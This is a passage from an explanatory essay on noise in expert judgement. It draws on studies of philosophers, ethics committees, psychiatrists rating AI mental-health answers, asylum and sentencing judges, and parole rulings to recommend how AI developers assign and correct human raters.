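Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, reviews a decade of such tests and concludes that philosophers' special skill at judging cases is "largely a myth". He considers two forms the skill could take. One is mastery, as in chess, where a player rated 2400 loses to a club player rated 1800 in fewer than 1% of games. The other is immunity, where philosophers would judge much as laypeople do but be less affected by irrelevant factors.

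Horvath cites several comparisons in which philosophers and laypeople gave similar verdicts as evidence against mastery. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if most people already judge simple cases well, experts will agree with them and would show an advantage only in harder cases.

The evidence that experts are not immune to bias is more direct. Löhr asked philosophers about several versions of the "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its user a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences. The philosophers were somewhat more consistent than laypeople, but 29% of them gave inconsistent answers. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer added four intermediate options to a version of the Push case. The extra options changed how ethicists judged the original two, pushing and doing nothing, but had no significant effect on laypeople's judgments. Not every reported bias has held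 up. Horvath and Wiegmann found no sign that philosophers judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves, although an earlier study had reported this effect. Horvath also doubts a report that the smell of disinfectant affected philosophers' moral judgments.

Philosophers may lack immunity because they get little feedback. An ethicist may never learn that a verdict was wrong, unlike a chess player, who soon learns that a move was bad. Andow (2015), however, argues in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable* that philosophers receive enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. If that feedback comes mainly from colleagues, it could make philosophers' judgments more alike without making them more accurate. That would be enough for consistency, but the experiments give little sign that philosophers' judgments are more alike.

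Ethicists may still be good at working out what different moral positions imply. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, distinguishes strong from weak moral experts. A strong expert knows which moral position is correct and can work out what it implies. A weak expert can reliably work out what each of several possibly correct positions implies, without knowing which is correct. Mintz-Woo thinks moral philosophers are well placed to be weak experts. Even if some group held the right moral beliefs more often than others, there would be no generally reliable way to identify it.

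The two roles call for different questions. An expert who is asked "Is this answer ethically acceptable?" has to give a verdict that weak experts have no special authority to give. "Does this answer respect the patient's right to refuse treatment?" includes the standard, so the expert judges only whether the answer meets it. Experts who graded answers against *MoReBench*'s written criteria agreed closely, which fits the idea that ethicists are more consistent at the second task. But this result comes from a single pair of graders, and the legal and finance experts who did similar work for *PRBench* agreed less.

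### Research ethics committees

Philosophers in these experiments answered alone, usually in a minute or two, and nothing depended on their answers. Research ethics committees, by contrast, read a full application, discuss it and explain their decision in writing, and that decision determines whether a study on human participants can go ahead. If discussion evened out members' differences, different committees should reach similar decisions on the same application.

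In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported the results of submitting one health research protocol at 43 American sites. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a faster "expedited" review, 31 gave it a full review, and one rejected it. The sites differed mostly in how closely they reviewed the study, not in whether they approved it.

Committees in an international clinical study called PARITY varied in similar ways. According to *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* (2024), 47 of 62 sites required review by the full committee, and 44 of 60 allowed the researchers to waive consent. The sites were in different countries, so local law may account for some of the variation. However, *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a study that 14 American hospitals approved without asking for revisions.

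A single protocol is weak evidence of how consistent committees generally are, particularly since researchers are more likely to write about a frustrating experience than a smooth one. In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* (2006), Angell, Sutton and colleagues avoided this problem by sending 18 applications to the same three committees in the English Midlands over a year. Each application had one lead committee, whose decision counted. The other two received it among their ordinary work, not marked as a test, although members may sometimes have guessed.

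The committees could approve an application, ask for changes or more information before deciding (a "provisional" opinion), reject it, or declare it outside their remit. All three gave the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications. Kappa was 0.286, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.73, so the true level of agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to quite good.

Angell and colleagues published every decision, and these show why kappa was so low. To calculate it, they counted the only approval as provisional, which made 43 of the 54 decisions provisional. Two committees agreed about 76% of the time, but committees that decided at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 66% of the time.

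The committees differed most on rejections. Of the six applications that at least one committee rejected, all three rejected only one. A researcher with a weak application therefore had a fair chance of getting a different result from another committee. One committee rejected five applications, while the other two rejected two each. The committee that rejected five was also the only one to approve an application outright, so a simple ranking by strictness would not describe it well. Judges in the Second Circuit were hard to rank for the same reason.

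In the sample, no committee approved an application that another rejected. Such splits are rarer than disagreements over what the researchers should change. This is somewhat reassuring, but counts of matching decisions can overstate agreement, because two committees that both give a provisional opinion may want quite different revisions. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) examined the 54 letters that the three committees wrote about these applications. Informed consent was the most common concern, followed by scientific design and the protection of participants.

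*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (2017) describes Shared Ethical Debate, a noise audit run by the body that coordinates 67 ethics committees in England. In each round, several committees review the same project. After more than 20 rounds, the committees' decisions had become more consistent, but the reasons in their minutes still varied widely. The same pattern could occur in a panel that rates a model's answers. If two raters both give an answer 3 out of 5, one because it is too blunt and the other because it omits a warning, their scores match even though they want the model to learn different things.

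### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested expert raters on AI outputs. They wrote 90 messages like those a person with a mental health problem might send, covering ten risks, such as a model supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion. For each risk, they varied how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, which produced 360 answers.

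Three certified psychiatrists scored each answer on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using a rubric that described every level. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing where they differed. They then worked independently, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The table shows each psychiatrist's average score and the intraclass correlation (ICC) for single scores.

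| Factor | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
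| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

By a common guideline, any ICC below 0.40 is poor. Even the average of all three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the factor.

Most of the averages are close to 4, so the ICCs may be low partly because the answers were of similar quality. Jafari and colleagues measured the disagreement in points, as how far the three scores lay from their mean on average. If two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 5, this distance is 0.44. For answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where the psychiatrists agreed most, it was 0.46. The typical disagreement was therefore modest, but when most answers are fairly good, a one-point difference between raters can easily be larger than the difference between two answers. A reward based on one psychiatrist's scores would then depend more on the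 rater than on the answer.

#### The most contested answers

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers to people with hallucinations (0.602) and suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant but modest, at 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). The pattern was clearer among the ten answers with the widest disagreement. Seven of them, including the top six, concerned suicide or self-harm, where developers most need clear feedback.

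Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. In field trials of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. A rater who sees only one message and one reply has much less information. Psychiatrist B described having to imagine who was receiving each answer and pointed out that a colleague might imagine someone else.

#### Boundaries and disclaimers

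The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a model made its limits clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this factor, while A's scores were spread across 3, 4 and 5. In later interviews, C explained that a high score required the model to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A required only that an answer not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help.

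The rubric may have contributed to this. It required a "clear role statement" and, when warranted, a recommendation of professional care for a 4, and it described a 2 as an answer that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that sends the user to a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI fits neither description. Each psychiatrist had to decide whether the referral or the missing disclosure mattered more, so the scores reflect an unclear rubric as well as different views about what an AI should disclose.

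Much of the disagreement on boundaries was level noise. The three averages alone imply level noise of about 0.74 points, compared with 0.16 on active listening, the factor with the highest ICC. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance, was −0.203 for boundaries. A large gap in average strictness can make alpha negative by itself, and the small positive ICC suggests that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in weakly similar orders. Jafari and colleagues instead take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low.

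However, C gave the highest scores of the three raters on the two harm factors, where the rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm. If C used the scale as written, C considered the answers less dangerous than the other two raters did, but worse at showing empathy and stating their limits. Adjusting for C's overall average would therefore make the harm scores less comparable, so a developer would have to adjust for each factor separately.

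The eight factors may not have measured eight different things. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished them. Psychiatrist B's scores for empathy and boundaries were also highly correlated (0.901), while psychiatrist C's were almost uncorrelated (0.051). B may have formed one overall impression of an answer and based most of the scores on it.

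#### Three clinical outlooks

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and concluded that the three had different but coherent approaches. Psychiatrist A put safety first and checked whether each answer could hurt someone. An answer that avoided harm generally passed, even if it did little to help. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could fail by driving the person away. C emphasised culture and circumstances. Since a model can't determine how isolated its users are or who they can turn to, C wanted it to be explicit about its limits.

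These outlooks explain some of the scores well, especially A's high averages and C's low marks for boundaries, but they fit the harm scores less well. B seemed to see the most danger, giving the lowest scores on both harm factors, even though it was a different psychiatrist who put safety first. The researchers also held the interviews after the scoring and used them to look for explanations of the patterns they had found. Like the federal judges who named their goals after choosing a sentence, the psychiatrists may have worked out some of their justifications afterward.

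#### The limits of a three-person panel

The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. Another psychiatrist who puts safety first might score quite differently from A. All three trained in the United States, and a panel this small can't establish how much strictness varies in the profession. Jafari and colleagues therefore call their result an existence proof, which shows that qualified experts can disagree this much after a calibration session but not how often they do.

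The psychiatrists also scored each answer only once, so some of the disagreement may be occasion noise. The experiments on philosophers suggest this noise may not be negligible. A larger panel, with several psychiatrists of each outlook who all scored some answers twice, could separate the effects of outlook, personal habit and day-to-day variation.

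## Deciding which expert rates which case

An audit in which every expert judges the same cases is expensive. An organisation's ordinary records can also show whether some experts are stricter than others, as long as cases were assigned at random.

### Why assignment by lot works

Suppose a clerk divides 800 asylum cases at random between two judges. Each judge gets nearly the same mix of claims, even on features that nobody recorded, such as how believable an applicant is in person. If both judges apply the same standard and would grant 40% of such claims, their grant rates will differ by more than 7 percentage points only about one time in twenty. A gap of 30 points therefore has to come from the judges, or from something that comes with them, such as the government lawyer who usually appears in their courtroom. If each judge hears only 25 cases, however, chance alone will produce a gap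 of more than about 27 points one time in twenty.

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, used this method to compare sentences. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* covers 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants from 2016 to 2020. In each of 159 courthouses, TRAC measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the judges' median prison sentences.

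| Gap between highest and lowest median | Courthouses |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 1–6 months | 30 |
| 7–12 months | 34 |
| 13–24 months | 44 |
| 25–60 months | 39 |
| More than 60 months | 5 |

The gap was 16 months or more in half of the courthouses. Philadelphia had one of the widest, with medians from 0 to 64 months among its 23 judges. A median of 0 means at least half of that judge's defendants received no prison time. The other judges' medians were spread across the range, so the gap did not depend on one unusual judge.

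These gaps include some sampling error, because TRAC accepted judges with as few as 50 defendants. The distance between the two extremes also tends to grow with the number of judges. For a panel of raters, a better measure uses everyone's average and subtracts the variation that chance would produce:

level noise² ≈ variance of the raters' averages − (variance of one rater's scores ÷ number of scores per rater).

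If each rater scores 25 random items and a rater's scores have a variance of 2.25, chance adds 2.25/25, or 0.09, to the variance of the raters' averages. If that variance is 0.25, subtracting 0.09 gives a level noise² of about 0.16, so level noise is about 0.4 points. Without the subtraction, the estimate would have been 0.5 points.

### Asylum officers and judges

In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) applied the method to asylum, where the main decision is whether to grant protection. They analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who interview people applying on their own initiative, and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges, who hear cases referred by officers and cases of people already facing deportation. Two further datasets covered 126,000 decisions by the immigration appeals board and 4,215 by the federal appeals courts.

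Applicants from some countries have stronger claims than others, and they settle in different regions. The researchers therefore compared adjudicators in the same office or court who had decided claims from the same country:

| Office or court | Applicants from | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum office, "Region H" | China | 0% | 68% | 15% |
| Asylum office, "Region C" | India | 3% | 88% | 39% |
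| Miami court | Colombia | 5% | 88% | 30% |
| Los Angeles court | China | 9% | 81% | 36% |
| San Francisco court | India | 3% | 84% | 52% |
| New York court | Albania | 5% | 96% | 67% |

Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors also counted outliers, meaning adjudicators whose grant rate differed from the local average by more than half of that average. They found that 31 of Region H's 52 officers were outliers on Chinese claims. That count is probably too high, because the average was 15%, so a difference of more than 7.5 points was enough, and the comparison included officers with as few as 25 Chinese cases. An officer with 25 cases and a 15% chance of granting each one would be an outlier about a quarter of the time just by luck. But one officer decided 273 Chinese claims and granted none, which chance can't explain.

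The outlier measure also makes offices with high grant rates look more consistent, because their officers must differ from the average by more percentage points to count as outliers. Comparing offices with similar averages is fairer. Region A granted 35% of claims from the countries studied and Region G granted 38%, but 6% of Region A's officers were outliers, compared with 35% of Region G's. Every new officer took the same five-week course and a supervisor reviewed every decision, so training and review alone did not ensure consistency.

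#### Sex and work history

Among immigration judges, women granted asylum in 53.8% of cases and men in 37.3%. Judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted 48.2%, and those who had worked there for eleven years or more granted 31.3%. Women were less likely to have worked there, but this did not account for the gap between the sexes, since among judges with no enforcement background women granted 59.4% and men 39.6%.

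These comparisons are weaker evidence than the gaps within a single court because they combine judges from different courts, and random assignment makes caseloads comparable only within each court. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues still found both relationships in regressions that held other recorded characteristics constant. But judges' sex and careers aren't randomly assigned, so people who spend a decade in enforcement may have been more sceptical of asylum claims to begin with. Male and female asylum officers had similar grant rates (44% and 41%), so the gap among judges may not hold in other professions. A developer should record raters' backgrounds but shouldn't use them to predict who will be strict.

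### When the comparison breaks down

A wide spread in outcomes does not by itself show that the decision-makers differ. In a 1972 article that Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors cite, Dixon reported how often each of 252 disability hearing examiners had overturned a denial of benefits. Nineteen overturned the denial in 66–80% of their cases, and 26 in only 21–30%. The second group may have been stricter or may have received weaker claims, depending on how the agency assigned claims to examiners.

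Immigration courts assign most new cases automatically, but administrators can move cases by hand to even out workloads, and a case that returns to the court usually goes back to its original judge. Some judges also have specialised dockets, such as cases involving detained people or children. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* shows how much a judge's denial rate can change with the docket. One judge denied 27% of claims at the main New York court and 82% after moving to the court for detained people in the same city. Another denied 14% in San Francisco and 95% in Cleveland. These examples are extreme, and the median change among judges who served on more than one court was about 9 percentage points.

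Expert rating, like some courts, needs to send certain cases to specialists. A pharmacist should check drug doses, and a psychiatrist should read the answers about suicide. The psychiatrist's average rating may then be low because those answers are worse. The US Patent Office, the main example in *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025), also divides work by specialty. It sorts applications by technology and sends each to a group of specialists called an art unit. Each application then goes, effectively at random, to one of the examiners working in that unit at the time.

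Researchers therefore measure an examiner's relative leniency, which is the examiner's grant rate minus the unit's. An examiner who grants 70% of applications in a unit that grants 80% is strict, while one who grants 60% in a unit that grants 45% is lenient. In the same way, a developer can assign items at random among the raters qualified for each subject and compare raters only within that group.

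#### Changes over time

Comparisons also fail when experts work in different periods. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* found that, over roughly the six years to 2016, the typical asylum seeker faced a 56.8-point gap between the strictest and most lenient judges in the same court. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that, over the six years to August 2025, judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. But the national grant rate fell from over 50% to 19.2% during part of that later period, so a judge who decided most cases early would look more lenient than one who started late. This could explain some of a 90-point gap, but not most of it.

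Grant rates have since fallen further, to 5.5% in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to about 38% of those employed at the end of 2024. Only 43% of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026 had been serving before President Trump took office. OPB's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026) counts only permanent judges, whose number fell from 726 to 553 in a year.

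The judges who left differed from those who stayed. People who had previously defended immigrants made up the largest share of the 70 fired judges in an NPR analysis broadcast by KYUK (2025). Schuettler (2025), in *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*, found that the New York judges most likely to grant asylum were the ones fired. Two-thirds of new judges listed no immigration law experience in their official biographies, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

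New appointments explain only part of the fall in grant rates. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, and three quarters of them denied a larger share of their cases at the end than at the start. Changes in policy and in the mix of cases may have contributed.

A developer could produce a similar shift by dismissing the raters with the highest averages. The remaining raters would agree more, but the panel's average would fall. Unless the dismissed raters had been wrong, the developer would have reduced noise by introducing bias. Similarly, Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors point out that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be deciding correctly while stricter colleagues pull down the average.

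### Judges with the same average can still disagree

Random assignment can reveal level noise, but it gives much less information about pattern noise. Suppose one judge votes for the prosecution in 50% of cases and another in 60%. Sigstad explains in *Monotonicity among Judges* that if they heard the same cases, they would have to disagree in at least 10% of them. They could disagree in any share of cases up to 90%, since their votes for the prosecution need to coincide in only 10%.

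Comparing averages for separate types of case helps somewhat, because it can show disagreements that overall grant rates miss. In Region C, only one officer in eleven was an outlier across all the countries studied. On Chinese claims, 3 of 42 officers were outliers, compared with 15 of 39 on Indian claims. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors suggest that the officers disagreed about how much persecution there was in India or how many Indian applicants were lying.

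Even averages for one type of case can hide disagreement about individual cases. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) studied Canadian refugee appeals, using a second judge's later review of cases to check the first judge's decisions. Norris estimated that judges who approve the same share of claimants still disagree about 13% of all claimants.

Statistics based on matching similar cases have the same weakness. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) analysed nearly 6 million immigration proceedings and gave each judge a "cohort consistency" score. The score measures how often a judge's decisions match those of other judges in the same court, on applicants of the same nationality, in the same five-year period. But the other judges decided different applicants' cases. A group of judges who grant half of all claims will therefore score about 0.5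 even if they would agree on every applicant, while a group who grant 5.5% will score about 0.9 even if they pick the successful applicants at random.

#### Are strict judges strict in every case?

Sigstad's study of court panels, cited earlier as evidence on pattern noise, ranks the judges on each panel by how often they vote for the prosecution. A case is inconsistent with the ranking if a more lenient judge votes for the prosecution while a stricter one votes against it.

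| Court | Cases that break the ranking | Cases in which the most lenient judge is harsher than the strictest |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo appeal court | 35% | 4.3% |
| Brazilian Superior Court | 49% | 2.6% |
| US Supreme Court | 42% | 1.1% |

Average strictness is a good guide to how the two most extreme judges compare but a poor one to the order of the judges between them. When a Supreme Court case departed from the ranking, it did so for an average of 3.3 of the 36 possible pairs of justices. The Brazilian Superior Court figures come from only 76 cases, while the other two courts supplied more than 1,300 each.

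A weaker rule held more often. In about 90% or more of the cases, the judges who voted for the prosecution were stricter on average than those who voted against it. Mungan (2026), in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, argues from a mathematical model that even this rule can fail, particularly when judges have no strong presumption either way, so a developer shouldn't assume it holds for a new panel.

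Sigstad also tested whether ordinary court records would have revealed the broken rankings, by treating each vote as if it came from a separate, randomly assigned case. The standard statistical tests gave no sound evidence of a problem. For example, judges who were strict on drug crimes also tended to be strict on other crimes, so a check by type of case looked reassuring. A developer with only one rating per item could likewise be falsely reassured.

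Judges on a panel influence each other's votes. In São Paulo, when a colleague was 10 points stricter, a judge's chance of voting for the prosecution rose by about 3.5 points. Panel votes therefore probably understate how much judges would disagree if they worked alone, although the effect on the rankings is harder to predict.

### What this means for scores and comparisons

Suppose a large panel would give answer 1 an average score of 4 and answer 2 an average of 5. One lenient rater scores everything a point too high, and one strict rater scores everything a point too low.

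| | Panel's average | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Answer 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Both raters prefer answer 2. But if the lenient rater scores only answer 1 and the strict rater scores only answer 2, the recorded scores are 5 and 4, and the worse answer gets the higher reward. The difference between raters can be larger in practice. In the study of mental health answers, two of the psychiatrists had average scores for boundaries and disclaimers that were 1.69 points apart on a five-point scale.

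When one rater compares both answers, level noise cancels. Let q₁ and q₂ be the panel's average scores for the two answers, L the rater's general leniency, and P₁ and P₂ the rater's particular reactions to each answer. The rater's scores differ by

(q₁ + L + P₁) − (q₂ + L + P₂) = (q₁ − q₂) + (P₁ − P₂).

L appears in both scores and cancels when they are subtracted, but the reactions remain. In the example, q₁ − q₂ is −1. If the lenient rater adds 2 points to answer 1 for its tone, the score difference becomes +1, and the rater picks the worse answer. With two different raters, a and b, the score difference also includes Lₐ − L_b, which was 2 points in the example.

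In the survey of 208 federal judges, level noise² was about 7.2 squared years for prison terms and pattern noise² was about 11.4. With these figures, if two different judges sentence two offenders, the noise in the difference between the sentences is √(2 × 7.2 + 2 × 11.4), or about 6.1 years. If one judge sentences both, and reacts to each independently, the level noise cancels and the noise in the difference is √(2 × 11.4), or about 4.8 years, which is only about a fifth lower.

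Pairwise comparisons of AI answers should do better than this, because both answers respond to the same question. A rater who is unusually harsh on anything about suicide is harsh on both, so that part of the pattern noise cancels too. The comparison still reflects the rater's reaction to differences between the answers, such as a disclaimer that appears in only one.

Some of a rater's general habits still affect comparisons. If the form allows ties, some raters may declare them more readily than others. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of language models as judges, excluded one model partly because it called 88.5% of pairs a tie, compared with an average of 3.4% for the others. Raters may also favour whichever answer comes first. To guard against this, the study had each of four models judge every pair in both orders, which took 9,312 judgments for 194 prompts. Few studies could afford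 to pay psychiatrists for that many judgments.

### Choosing an assignment design

The simplest precaution is to have the same rater score every answer to a given question. A rater's general harshness or leniency then cancels out, as it does in direct comparisons, provided the developer uses only the differences between those scores. A developer who also needs to know whether an answer is acceptable in itself has to compare scores across raters, so it matters more which rater gets which question.

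#### Random assignment

Software should assign items at random among the qualified raters, separately for each subject and each batch. If raters choose their own items, the cautious ones may avoid answers about self-harm, and their average scores will reflect what they avoided. Giving one model's answers to one rater and a second model's to another is just as harmful, because the developer can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the raters.

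#### Items that link raters

Some items should go to more than one rater, even if the budget allows only one rating for most of them. Without shared items, scores alone aren't enough to compare two groups of raters. If every score in one group is a point higher, those raters may be more lenient, or the answers they rated may be better. Random assignment makes the second explanation less likely, and comparing the groups' scores on shared items tests it directly.

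How raters share cases affects precision. Suppose ten raters each have a pattern noise² (including occasion noise) of 1. The table compares three designs that each require 225 extra ratings.

| Design | Items with more than one rater | Standard error of the difference between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: A and B share 25 items, B and C share another 25, and so on | 225 | 0.28 for neighbours, 0.85 for the two ends |
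| All ten raters score the same 25 items | 25 | 0.28 |
| Every pair of raters shares 5 items | 225 | 0.28 |

In a chain, errors accumulate over nine links, so the developer learns little about how the first rater compares with the last. The other two designs are equally precise. Having everyone score the same items is easier to organise and also serves as a small noise audit. Sharing items between every pair covers more kinds of material, so a few odd items are less likely to distort the results.

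#### Rater offsets

The developer can then estimate how lenient each rater is and subtract it. The usual model is

score = quality of the item + rater's offset + remaining noise,

with the offsets set to average zero across the panel. This corrects for differences between raters but leaves any bias that the whole panel shares.

An offset based on few ratings should be smaller than the raw difference between the rater's average and the panel's. In the earlier example, level noise² was 0.16 and sampling error added 0.09, so only 0.16/0.25, or 64%, of the variance in raters' averages came from real differences between raters. If one of those raters averages one point above the panel, the best estimate of the offset is about 0.64.

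Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues warn that, in research on patents, an examiner's grant rate includes the decision under study, which contaminates the comparison. They recommend leaving that decision out when estimating leniency. The same applies to raters with few items. If a rater has scored ten answers, the average that the developer subtracts from each score includes a tenth of that score.

Separate offsets for each subject can also remove some pattern noise, such as the disagreement over Region C's Indian claims, if there are enough ratings to estimate each offset. They don't remove raters' reactions to individual answers, and reducing the effect of those reactions takes several raters per item.

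#### Records

The developer can make these corrections only if it knows which expert rated which case. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors could not compare members of the immigration appeals board because the Justice Department said it kept no statistics on individual members' decisions. The asylum offices, by contrast, replaced each officer's name with a number and each region's name with a letter, which was enough to measure the disparities.

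A rating dataset should likewise include a code for each rater, the time of each rating, the order in which the answers appeared and the version of the instructions. It should also record which raters were eligible for each item, and any item that a rater skipped or a manager reassigned. Later users can then check whether the assignment was random, for example by testing whether strict and lenient raters received questions of the same type and length.

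## Setting the order and timing of rating sessions

Random assignment keeps one rater from getting most of the easy items, but the same rater may still score an item differently at the end of a session than at the start. The score could depend on the item's place in the queue, the time of day, or the order in which the rater reads the information. Place in the queue and time of day are easy to confuse, because a rater who reaches the thirtieth item has usually been working for hours. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole judges, and researchers still disagree about what it shows.

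### Parole rulings and meal breaks

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight judges made on 50 days. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and took two meal breaks, which divided the day into three sessions. Judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break.

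Danziger and colleagues suggest that making decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took longer (7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2), and the written decisions were nearly twice as long. When the analysis included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. But the two measures were correlated at 0.72, so the data can't separate them well. Every break combined food with rest, so the study can't show that hunger was the cause, although people often call the result the "hungry judge" effect.

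The drop is evidence about judges only if the late cases were as strong as the early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were. Judges chose when to stop without knowing which cases came next, and the order depended mostly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived. The lawyers waited in a room from which they couldn't follow the hearings, and when surveyed, they were unaware that position mattered.

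Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and heard a different account. According to Glöckner's summary in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session and were less likely to get parole. Judges might also try to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that they did not report whether it was still as large.

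#### How scheduling can imitate fatigue

Glöckner also found the effect suspiciously large. The drop in favorable parole rulings was 1.96 standard deviations, whereas 23 laboratories that tested mental depletion on 2,142 people had found an effect of only 0.04. He showed by simulation that part of the drop could appear even if judges never tired.

The simulation contained 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling. As in the real data, favourable rulings took longer on average. An imaginary judge worked in sessions of up to an hour, decided every case correctly and never started a case that would run past the end of the session. Any case postponed for this reason came first in the next session.

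Suppose five minutes remain. Only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to finish, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Among cases that fit, the favourable share is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

The same calculation gives 48% for the cases that don't fit. Favourable rulings become rare at the end of one session and common at the start of the next, even when the judge makes no error.

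This judge has to guess how long the next case will take. When Glöckner removed that foresight, the drop disappeared. A drop of about 15 points returned when he made neighbouring rulings slightly similar and discarded the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph. He concludes that scheduling could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points, which is less than Danziger and colleagues observed. Scheduling also can't easily explain why the first prisoners of the day did so well, since judges probably didn't hold long cases over from the previous day.

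#### A second set of rulings

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected 804 more rulings from the same setting, made between 2005 and 2008. The team included two of the three researchers from the 2011 study. The parole rate fell from 60% to around 30% over a session. After adjusting for the facts in the case files, they estimated that each additional place in the queue reduced a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points. By that estimate, the eleventh prisoner's chance was about 14 points lower than the first's.

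Meier and colleagues kept the last cases of each session, so discarding data can't explain their result. Of the 12 case characteristics they checked, only having a lawyer was related to position, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had claimed, but the drop remained after they controlled for this. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length.

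It is still not clear that the order was random. In 2011, Danziger and colleagues wrote that lawyers' arrival times nearly always determined it. Meier and colleagues report that, according to officials, the prison service set the order at random, and that late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. Only about 40% of the prisoners in the newer data had a lawyer.

The prisoners' later returns to prison are another reason for doubt. Each additional place in the queue raised a prisoner's chance of returning by about 0.9 points. Meier and colleagues think this is because later prisoners were less likely to get parole and so spent longer inside. On that assumption, parole reduces the chance of returning by 64 points (0.89 / 1.38), even though only 42% of the whole sample returned. The estimate is imprecise and applies only to borderline cases, so an effect this large can't be ruled out. But the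 same figures would appear if the prisoners at the end of the queue had been somewhat riskier in ways that the files didn't record.

The parole rate still declines over a session, but by roughly half as much as first reported. It remains uncertain how much of the decline comes from the judges rather than from the order of the cases.

#### What this suggests about tired raters

Even if fatigue made the parole judges harsher, it might not make raters harsher. Refusing parole is quick and leaves things as they are, but for someone rating a chatbot's answers, the easy option may be a middle score, a tie, or approval of anything without an obvious fault. The direction of the order effect also differs between courts. Meier and colleagues cite a study by Plonsky and others in which asylum judges, who decided up to five cases a day, were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants.

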